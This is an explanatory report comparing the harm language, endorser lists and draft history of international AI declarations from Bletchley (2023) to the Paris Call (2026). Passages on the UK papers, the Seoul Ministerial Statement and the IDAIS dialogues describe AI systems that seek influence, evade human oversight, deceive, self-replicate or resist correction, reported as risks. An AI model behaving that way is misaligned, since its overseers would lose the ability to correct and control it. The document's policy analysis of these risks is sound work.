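# Catastrophic-harm language in international AI declarations, from Bletchley to Paris

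## The summits, their documents and who agreed to them

International AI declarations are joint texts in which governments, and sometimes companies, set out their views on the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence and what they intend to do about them. The first was the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which came out of a summit at Bletchley Park, a country house in England, in November 2023. In it, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Other texts followed from Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and from two smaller groups of governments in autumn 2026. Some of these describe the danger in different words, and some do not mention catastrophe.

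The summit texts have different authors and different endorsers, and at least one text exists in more than one official version. A change of wording between two declarations may therefore reflect only a change in who had to agree, rather than a trend. The first step in judging any of them is to find the right text and establish who wrote it and who endorsed it.

The governments at Bletchley defined *frontier AI* as general-purpose AI models "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some specialised systems with harmful capabilities. The definition is relative and names no particular model or size, so it covers far stronger systems in late 2026 than it did in 2023.

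*Misuse* means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for instance to break into computer networks or help build a biological weapon. *Loss of control* means people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, whether or not anyone meant harm. A *harm term* is the word a text uses for how bad an outcome could be, such as "catastrophic", "severe" or "serious". Harm terms are separate from kinds of danger, so governments can name loss of control as a risk without using a harm term.

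### The sequence from Bletchley to the Paris Call

The UK's AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023 produced one government text, the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and China agreed to it, along with India, Brazil, Japan and several European states. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

The AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024 produced four texts. Three came from governments, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted all three in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, a general text on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity. They also agreed to its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, which concerns cooperation on the science of AI safety. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the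 Seoul Ministerial Statement. It is the longest of the three and the only one with the passages on "severe risks".

China is on none of the three lists. Compared with the Bletchley list, the ministers' list also omits Brazil and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

The fourth Seoul text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is a set of promises by companies. The UK and South Korean governments obtained them from 16 developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). One signatory, Zhipu.ai, is Chinese, but its promise does not substitute for the Chinese state's missing signature. Governments are not parties to the commitments, which the leaders merely "note" in the Seoul Declaration. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit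 2024* (2024) records that organisations were added on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which brings the total to 20.

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, which produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Reuters reported that China signed the statement but the United States and Britain did not. A year later India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and China, the United States, Britain and Russia all endorsed its declaration. The list of endorsers in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) is by far the broadest in the series.

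The two texts of autumn 2026 came from outside the summit series. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of political leaders, AI executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed together. Some paragraphs contain promises by "policy makers" and others by "developers of frontier models", so signing does not commit a party to every promise.

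Two texts issued 21 months apart therefore carry the name of Paris, and their titles are easy to confuse. The French presidency (the Élysée) published the newer one as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). News reports had already called the 2025 statement a declaration, so "Paris declaration" is ambiguous without a year. The distinction matters here because only the signatories of the 2026 text named loss of control as a risk. Below, "Paris Statement" means the text of February 2025 and "Paris Call" means the text of November 2026.

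| Date | Document | Kind of author | Parties | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None of the leading AI powers |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | National leaders and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | China, India |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | National leaders and the EU | The same 10 countries and the EU | China, India |
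| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies | 16 companies; 20 from February 2025 | Nvidia, until February 2025 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris Statement | Governments and international organisations | 58 countries in the first count; 64 signatories in a later one | United States, United Kingdom |
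| 18–19 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Governments and international organisations | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February | None of the leading AI powers |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control | Individual leaders and foreign ministers | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; 26 countries by 25 September | United States, China |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Governments and companies, with civil-society signers | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch government's list | United States, China; Google, Meta |

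Only five of the nine companies on the 2026 Dutch list had also made the Seoul commitments in 2024: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

### How a host gets a text agreed

No treaty or charter sets out how these declarations are made. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) described the meetings as an improvised sequence whose organisers still had to settle hosting, the secretariat, the choice of participants and the agenda. In practice the host has considerable power, because it decides whom to invite and, usually, who drafts the text.

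In summit diplomacy, the host's officials normally write a first draft and send it to the invited governments, whose ministries may strike out a word, insert a phrase such as "where appropriate", or add a favourite initiative. The host then circulates new drafts until no one who matters to it still objects. There is usually no vote, and consensus means only that every remaining party can accept the text.

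Under consensus, a single determined government can get a word removed, so the absence of "catastrophic" from a text is weak evidence of what most of the parties believed. Its presence is somewhat better evidence because every party accepted it, though some may have cared little either way. If a government rejects the draft and the others refuse to change it, the host has to choose between a weaker text and fewer parties.

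Council records offer a rare look at how the EU approved the Paris Statement before its publication. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments decide jointly, opened a written procedure (a vote by correspondence) on 5 February 2025, extended it twice and closed it at 19:09 the next evening. *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all delegations voted to let the European Commission endorse the statement on behalf of the Union. Italy agreed but entered a reservation in the minutes, saying it would decide later whether to join a public-interest AI platform announced in the statement, because too few details were available.

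On 7 February, days before the Paris summit opened, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent delegations a copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The opening line still read "Participants from XX countries". Negotiators had a text they expected to adopt but did not yet know how many countries would adopt it. At least in this case, the speeches at the summit had little influence on the wording.

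The EU also complicates the count of parties. It can be a party alongside its own member states, as it was at Bletchley and Seoul, but its endorsement does not put every member state on the list. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, for example, lists the EU but not Sweden or Poland.

The Norwegian and Finnish leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) as a short appeal and gathered signatures for it. This approach gives later signers little chance to negotiate the text, which makes it easier to keep the wording strong, but the appeal starts with fewer names than a negotiated declaration. Its 22 signers are officeholders rather than states. They include the president and prime minister of Finland, the president of the European Commission, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

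### Why party lists disagree

Most of these texts stayed open to new parties after their launch, so any count of signatories is accurate only for its date. The Paris Call shows how quickly a count can change. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by the technology site The Next Web on the evening of 10 November 2026, reported that six countries and ten companies had signed. Those figures match the official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. The six countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the list also includes four civil-society signatories.

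But by the time her report came out, the Dutch government had posted a list with nine countries and nine companies. This later list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI and the civil-society signers. Both lists give 9 November as the signing date, even for the three new countries.

Ottawa had noted that the statement remained open to endorsements and that an update was under way, so its list was provisional rather than mistaken. The later Dutch list is the better source for the countries. The evidence on Sakana AI is thinner. The company may have withdrawn, or an official may have dropped its name by accident, and the Dutch page doesn't show which. It is safe to say only that Sakana AI was on the first official list and not on the later one. The most serious error concerns Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit. A writer who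 relied on the first count would wrongly report that Britain had stayed out of the Paris Call.

The copies also differ in their wording. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories call for immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, probably because Canada posted a slightly earlier draft. Verification means checking whether parties do what they promised. Someone working from the Canadian copy could wrongly conclude that the signatories had not made it a priority. The French version is the natural one to quote because France hosted the summit, and the Dutch copy agrees with it.

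The New Delhi endorsement counts of 88, 89 and 91 are all correct, and evidently reflect different dates. India's government first announced 88 endorsements, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) dated that figure to 21 February and attributed the rise to 91 to the addition of Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The Belgrade embassy's list has 89 entries, comprising 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so the embassy evidently copied the list after Bangladesh joined and before the other two did. Describing the final total as "91 countries" would be wrong because it includes organisations.

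The figures for the Paris Statement are also not directly comparable. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the closing day, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories. The second figure includes the EU and the African Union Commission, so the difference of six does not show that six more countries signed.

The number of backers reported for the Call for Control depends on the date and on whether leaders or countries are counted. At the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) announced 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission, and noted that Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China were missing. By 25 September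 the total had reached 26 countries, according to the Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026), still without the United States and China, the two largest AI powers. A usable citation therefore gives the number, what it counts and the date.

Taking part in talks does not mean that a government signed the resulting text either. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions on 9 November that led to the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign. Because each host draws up its own guest list, a country that is missing from a text may have read the draft and refused to sign, or may never have been asked. Saying that a government rejected a declaration therefore requires further evidence, such as a statement from that government.

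## What the Bletchley Declaration says about catastrophic harm

The Bletchley Declaration mentions catastrophe only once, in its fourth paragraph. The governments wrote there that the "most significant capabilities" of frontier AI created a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", which could be "either deliberate or unintentional".

Much of the rest of the Declaration was familiar by 2023. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven et al., 2024) compares the Declaration with earlier international agreements, such as the OECD's AI principles. Those agreements already covered fairness, privacy, human oversight and nearly everything else in the third paragraph, apart from deceptive AI-generated content. The material on frontier-model risks was new. Anyone who cites Bletchley as evidence of what governments believe about AI catastrophe is therefore relying on one sentence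 and the few around it.

### The sentence, piece by piece

A description of harm can specify how likely the harm is, how severe it is, who suffers it, whether it is intended and what causes it. The Bletchley sentence specifies only some of these.

In the Bletchley Declaration, "potential for" means that something could happen, without indicating how likely it is. A minister could sign the Declaration whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five or one in a million, so a signature is not evidence that a government thought catastrophe probable. But a government convinced that frontier AI could never cause a catastrophe would have had to object or sign a statement it thought false.

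"Serious, even catastrophic" describes a range of harm, from serious to catastrophic at the extreme. The governments defined neither word, so the text doesn't establish where serious harm becomes catastrophic. They agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it would be inaccurate to write that they called its risks catastrophic, because that describes the whole range by its extreme.

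The governments also didn't specify who would suffer. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) says the countries agreed that AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The reporter added "to humanity", which changes the meaning considerably, because a catastrophe can strike a city or a country's banking system and leave most of humanity unaffected.

The phrase "either deliberate or unintentional" is the broadest part of the sentence. It covers harm from attackers, careless operators and systems that behave in ways nobody wanted, so a signatory could not later argue that the sentence excludes accidents. The phrase leaves unclear whose intention counts. If an AI agent plans and carries out a computer intrusion that no person asked for, the harm is most naturally read as unintentional, since the rest of the paragraph is about what humans intend.

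The last phrase also limits the claim to harm from the "most significant capabilities" of "these AI models", meaning the frontier models and specialised systems that the governments had just described. They did not list the capabilities they considered most significant. The wording excludes much of the harm that AI causes by performing badly, such as when a mediocre chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, which may be fatal. The governments dealt with risks in health, housing, justice and other parts of daily life in the third paragraph, where they used no term stronger than "significant risks".

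### The causes and domains

Earlier in the fourth paragraph, the governments named "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as causes of "substantial risks". *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it.

"Issues of control" is a mild expression that covers both a coding assistant that deletes files against instructions and a system that defeats every attempt to switch it off. Only the second is loss of control in the full sense, and the governments never used that term. A reader can still infer that loss of control may be catastrophic by combining two statements in the text, that control may fail unintentionally and that unintentional harm may be catastrophic. This is reasonable because control problems are the main unintended danger in the paragraph, but a careful writer would present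 it as an inference.

The Declaration says these problems arise partly because the models' capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This lack of understanding is part of the stated danger, which helps explain why so much of the Declaration concerns research.

The governments were "especially concerned" about risks in domains "such as" cybersecurity and biotechnology, so these two are examples rather than a full list. They mentioned disinformation separately, as an existing risk that frontier AI "may amplify". Christodorescu and colleagues gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples when they summarised the misuse risk. That is a sensible interpretation of the two domains, but the declaration mentions only biotechnology and does not name any kind of weapon.

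### What the governments left out

The Declaration sets no threshold of deaths or damage for catastrophic harm and does not estimate its probability. It describes it as "especially urgent" to deepen understanding of the risks and of actions to address them, but does not forecast when harm might come.

The governments also did not mention human extinction or an irreversible loss of control. The UK government used stronger language in a paper of its own that month. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* reported that some experts feared losing control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". "Permanent" matters because people can recover from many catastrophes, as Europe did from the Black Death.

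The declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm is broad enough to include human extinction, but the governments that signed it neither affirmed nor rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction.

### Three invented events

Suppose that criminals use a frontier model to break into a hospital network and disable it for a week. The harm is deliberate and the domain is cybersecurity. Surgeons would postpone operations, and some patients might die for lack of care. Few people would deny that this is serious, but the Bletchley Declaration does not define when serious harm becomes catastrophic, so one official could reasonably call the week a catastrophe and another a grave incident.

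Suppose a terrorist group engineers a virus with a model's help and the epidemic kills two million people. Everyone would agree that the harm was catastrophic, but they would argue about whether it stemmed from the model's capabilities, as the declaration's wording requires. Investigators would need to establish what the group could have done without the model. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, noted that it was unclear whether frontier systems gave would-be attackers anything beyond what a web search would, and studies had not yet controlled for that.

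The third event is an election swayed by a fabricated video. The governments named disinformation as a concern, and in the third paragraph they noted risks from manipulated and deceptive content. But nobody dies in this example, and the text does not indicate whether damage to an institution counts towards catastrophe, or whether the harm would include a war started by the wrongly elected candidate. Scope is also a problem, because a forger could make the video with an ordinary image tool, and then the harm would not come from a frontier model's most significant capabilities.

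Only the epidemic case is clear, because two million deaths would be catastrophic under any definition. If doctors had contained the outbreak after forty deaths, it would be as unclear as the hospital case. The phrase is good enough to record a shared worry, but it would give very little help to an official deciding whether to halt a particular model.

### From the extinction debate to the communiqué

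The public argument that led to Bletchley was about extinction. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the summit back to May 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed it. All three also met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month. They discussed existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably irreversible disaster) and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June.

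By September, the UK government had turned this concern into two categories of risk. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* lists misuse, which could cause "significant harm, including the loss of life", and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want "aligned with our values and intentions". The two causes in the Declaration are recognisably the same.

The word "catastrophic" was in the draft communiqué by mid-October. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on a leaked draft dated 16 October, which the hosts had circulated to the invited countries. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The published quotations from the draft can be compared with the final text.

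| Point | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm term | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Problem of control | Systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
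| Weight given to misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks", which "may arise" |
| Specialised AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Systems whose developers bear special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The negotiators kept "catastrophic" and, if anything, strengthened the word before it. They changed the description of the danger much more, which a reader looking only at the harm term would miss. They removed the reference to AI systems seeking influence for themselves, leaving a technical phrase about alignment that could be taken to mean ordinary malfunction. They also removed "dangerous", which appears nowhere in the final text.

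It is not known who asked for these changes. China, the United States or a European ministry may have objected, or British officials may have changed their minds. The evidence for the draft is also weaker than the number of news reports suggests. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) has the same quotations but credits them to the same Bloomberg leak, so it does not confirm them independently.

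The negotiators replaced the draft's adjective "dangerous", but it survived in one official place, the UK government's press release announcing the agreement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The release quotes the harm sentence correctly but later describes "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities", so it is a poor substitute for the declaration's text.

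The draft's most striking phrase also appears in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published on 25 October. Officials wrote there that some experts feared future systems would "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control, with potentially catastrophic consequences", but that others contested this. The draft is only nine days older than the published paper, so it is hard to tell which document the phrase came from. British officials were most likely working on both at once.

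In that paper, the UK government explained the danger much more fully than the Declaration did. People could lose control in two ways. They might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better, until taking them back became impractical. Or AI systems might act to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. A bad actor could create that disposition by giving a system such a goal, or it could arise from a goal that the developers never intended. For the result to be catastrophic, AI would also need some control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones. The government called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", but readers sometimes overlooked the caveats. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI credited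 the government with "the bold claim that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity".

A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), discusses existential risk by name. It drew on consultations with more than 50 experts and concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier systems. It also reports that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. The annex sets out three proposed pathways: a self-improving system might pursue its goal against human interests and resist correction; one company's model might come to underlie many critical systems and then fail; or people might grow irreversibly dependent on systems they did not understand. Both papers carry notices that they are not statements of government policy.

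Sunak made the argument publicly on 26 October. According to the transcript *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he warned that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity "could lose control of AI completely", and he quoted the extinction statement. Six days later his government published a declaration that did not mention extinction. Sunak had already discussed the idea in public, so its absence from the joint text was not an oversight. It is unknown whether Britain proposed the word to the other governments, and it does not appear in the published extracts from the draft.

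### What scientists were willing to sign

Scientists from China and the West signed a more strongly worded statement, released the day before the Bletchley summit. In the statement, included in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They had met near Oxford in October 2023 for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings whose first conveners included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The organisers' note, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), lists human extinction among the outcomes they hoped to prevent.

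Unlike the Bletchley sentence, that clause names a victim and gives a rough time horizon. The Chinese version is stronger still, because it uses *jiang*, which ordinarily means "will", where the English has "may pose". The scientists may not have intended the difference, but it is a good reason to check a text in every official language before quoting its harm terms.

The second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, is the closest comparison. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote its warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The phrase is built like Bletchley's, but it starts with "catastrophic", the governments' most severe term, and goes on to "existential". The Beijing group also proposed prohibiting the development of systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously,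 seek power, deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). The participants presented these red lines to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, "expressed enthusiasm".

The Beijing statement shows that prominent Chinese and Western experts could agree on the word "existential", but it is weak evidence that their governments could have done so four months earlier. Scientists sign for themselves, while a minister signs for a state and has to clear the wording with colleagues. People who accept an invitation to a meeting on extreme AI risk are also more worried than most.

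The word "catastrophic" was already in use in both countries. Wasil and Durgin's collection of statements includes a paper in which computer scientists at Peking University wrote that, by default, the result of an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability) "will inevitably be catastrophic". Four US senators wrote in 2024 that some risks from AI "could have catastrophic effects". Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views were.

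Later dialogues were more specific. According to the organisers' summary, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, participants in Shanghai in July 2025 declared that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the scientists at the fifth meeting, in London, predicted that non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year". Because this warning specifies an actor, a capability and a date, anyone can check it after about a year, unlike the Bletchley sentence, whose claim of "potential" no outcome could disprove.

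### How people received it in 2023

The Declaration's supporters valued it mainly for who signed it. Ritchie and colleagues call it a landmark because it was the first joint commitment on AI risk signed by all the leading AI nations. China's signature had been in doubt, since some Conservatives opposed inviting Beijing and the organisers did not know whether it would accept. Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. On this view, having both the United States and China sign mattered more than precise wording.

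Some later evidence supports this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the international attention of 2023, including the extinction statement, had helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though it ranked below economic growth. After the summit, a group of well-connected Chinese experts built a national body that could take part in international talks on frontier risks. The summit and the first Western safety institutes probably did more to prompt this than the choice of adjective in the declaration's fourth paragraph.

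Others were less impressed. Fortune (2023) called the Declaration "a pretty good snapshot" of how 28 countries and the EU then understood AI, but not a game changer. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about extinction from AI, one commenter under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording "maybe B+". The commenter welcomed the word "catastrophic" and noted that the governments had not mentioned AI takeover or everyone dying. The commenter found the number and importance of the signatories more impressive than the language.

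Ritchie and colleagues record that Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements on companies building powerful AI. He complained that Sunak had told the public of risks "which could end our way of life" and then declined to hurry. Stronger language about harm would not have satisfied Kyle, and might have made the gap between warning and action look worse.

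A third group thought that talk of catastrophe distracted from harms already under way. British officials reported this objection before the summit, in both October papers. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer they had consulted for the annex, raised a related doubt in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He argued that extrapolation often gives results "no better than random", so he doubted that thinking far ahead about AI would yield much. The national academies took a middle position in the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, asking for action on both the immediate effects of AI and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk".

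The objection applies better to the summit than to its declaration. The organisers chose frontier risks as the subject, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) shows that the first roundtable was about the misuse of frontier AI and global safety. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that the meeting had put long-term risks at the forefront and that this had stirred controversy. In the Declaration, though, bias, privacy, fairness and human rights come before any mention of frontier AI. The governments called all of these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them", which is at least as emphatic as anything they wrote about catastrophe.

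## How the Seoul documents define severe risks

None of the four texts from the Seoul summit of May 2024 uses the word "catastrophic". Ministers and companies wrote about "severe" risks instead. The national leaders' Seoul Declaration does not use "severe" either and mentions only "the broad range of risks from AI". The annexed Statement of Intent, on research cooperation, mentions "AI harms and safety incidents" but does not describe their severity. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources put all three government texts under the Declaration's title, so it is easy to cite the wrong one for "severe risks".

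The Seoul Ministerial Statement uses "severe" eight times but never attaches a number of deaths or a sum of money to it. It links the word to thresholds, which are stated levels of risk or capability that are supposed to prompt action. Readers can tell from Bletchley's phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" how bad the outcome could be, but to understand a threshold they need to know what it measures, whether safeguards count, who sets it and what happens when a model crosses it.

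### What the ministers called severe

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers described the role of governments as establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models on the market and promoting outside evaluations of models that "could pose severe risks". Governments would also work with companies, academics and others to identify the thresholds at which risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". A *mitigation* is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions.

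The words "without appropriate mitigations" mean that the threshold applies to a model before anyone adds safeguards. A model could cross it and still be safe to sell if its safeguards work. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, is therefore misleading, because a red line is normally a limit that nobody may cross. The ministers hoped to identify the threshold, but they did not promise to ban models that cross it.

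"Severe risk" is also ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A severe risk could then be any chance of a terrible outcome, or only a risk that is high after accounting for likelihood. If a model creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the outcome would be extremely severe, but the expected toll is one death a year, fewer than many household products cause. The ministers' wording doesn't settle which meaning they intended, because it refers both to capabilities that could "pose severe risks" and to a "level of risk" that would be severe.

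In their first example, in paragraph 1.3, the ministers say severe risks could come from a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. "Non-state actors" covers terrorists, cults and lone attackers but leaves out governments with weapons programmes. "Meaningfully" excludes a model that only repeats a textbook, although the ministers did not specify what to compare the model with. The wording is close to that of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which the ministers cite in the same paragraph and which barred states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

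The Ministerial Statement leaves nuclear weapons and cyberattacks out of its sentence on severe risks, although cybersecurity was one of the two domains that "especially concerned" the governments at Bletchley. It says only that severe risks "could be posed" in the ways it lists, so the list is open, and a government could later add cyberattacks without contradicting itself. But the statement is not evidence that 27 countries considered AI-enabled hacking a severe risk.

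The other example, in paragraph 1.4, is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers listed several ways a model might do this: getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting autonomously (copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running there) without a person's explicit approval. A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Either would be enough under the ministers' wording, so a developer could not dismiss the concern by pointing out that its model copies itself only when told to.

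This is much more explicit than Bletchley's "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Before Bletchley, negotiators had removed a draft phrase about systems that might "reduce human control". Seven months after that draft, ministers accepted a description of much the same danger, though China was no longer among the parties. They did not use the phrase "loss of control", and they hedged the description by noting in the same paragraph the importance of gathering more empirical data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can carry out many-step tasks on their own.

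In both paragraphs, the ministers described a route to harm but not the harm itself. Paragraph 1.3 therefore covers a model that helps a lone attacker make enough nerve agent to kill three people. Neither paragraph covers a model that brings down a country's payment system because of a programming error, though that could do far more damage.

### The companies' procedure

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government and South Korea announced a day before the Ministerial Statement, are more procedural. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it measures and limits severe risks from its models, and to follow roughly these steps:

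1. **Assess the risk.** The company examines its models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider how people might use or misuse a model and how well the safeguards work.
2. **Set the threshold.** It sets out the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It explains how it chose that point, gives examples of situations that would be intolerable, and monitors how close its models are getting.
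3. **Mitigate.** It sets out how it will keep risks within the threshold, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. **Decide.** It continues only if it judges that the *residual risk*, the risk left after mitigation, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

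The companies' threshold differs from the ministers'. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, explained that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. A risk can be severe without being intolerable. Heart surgery, for example, is severely risky, but surgeons perform it every day. Commentators often treat the two thresholds as the same. Koessler and colleagues, for instance, describe both texts as concerned with thresholds "above which risk would be unacceptable", but this is accurate only for the companies' text.

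The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" does not specify who decides. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, says each company's framework covers risks "deemed by it" to be intolerable. That must be right, since the companies undertake to set out the thresholds. They should do so with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so OpenAI would consult the US government and Zhipu.ai would consult the Chinese government. Neither government gets a veto. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks and frameworks, so a company could answer that outsiders take no part.

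Critics immediately objected to companies setting their own thresholds. Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Guardian that "companies determining what is safe and what is dangerous" was a problem, as quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, also regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set such limits. But in May 2024 no regulator had a threshold ready to impose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies with their own thresholds, and the commitments extended that practice to companies that had none.

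### What the companies left undefined

The commitments end with definitions of "frontier AI" and "home governments" but do not define "severe", "intolerable" or "adequately mitigated". The only general test is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company that wrote "we will not release models that do unacceptable harm" would fail this test, because two honest people could disagree about whether the same model did unacceptable harm.

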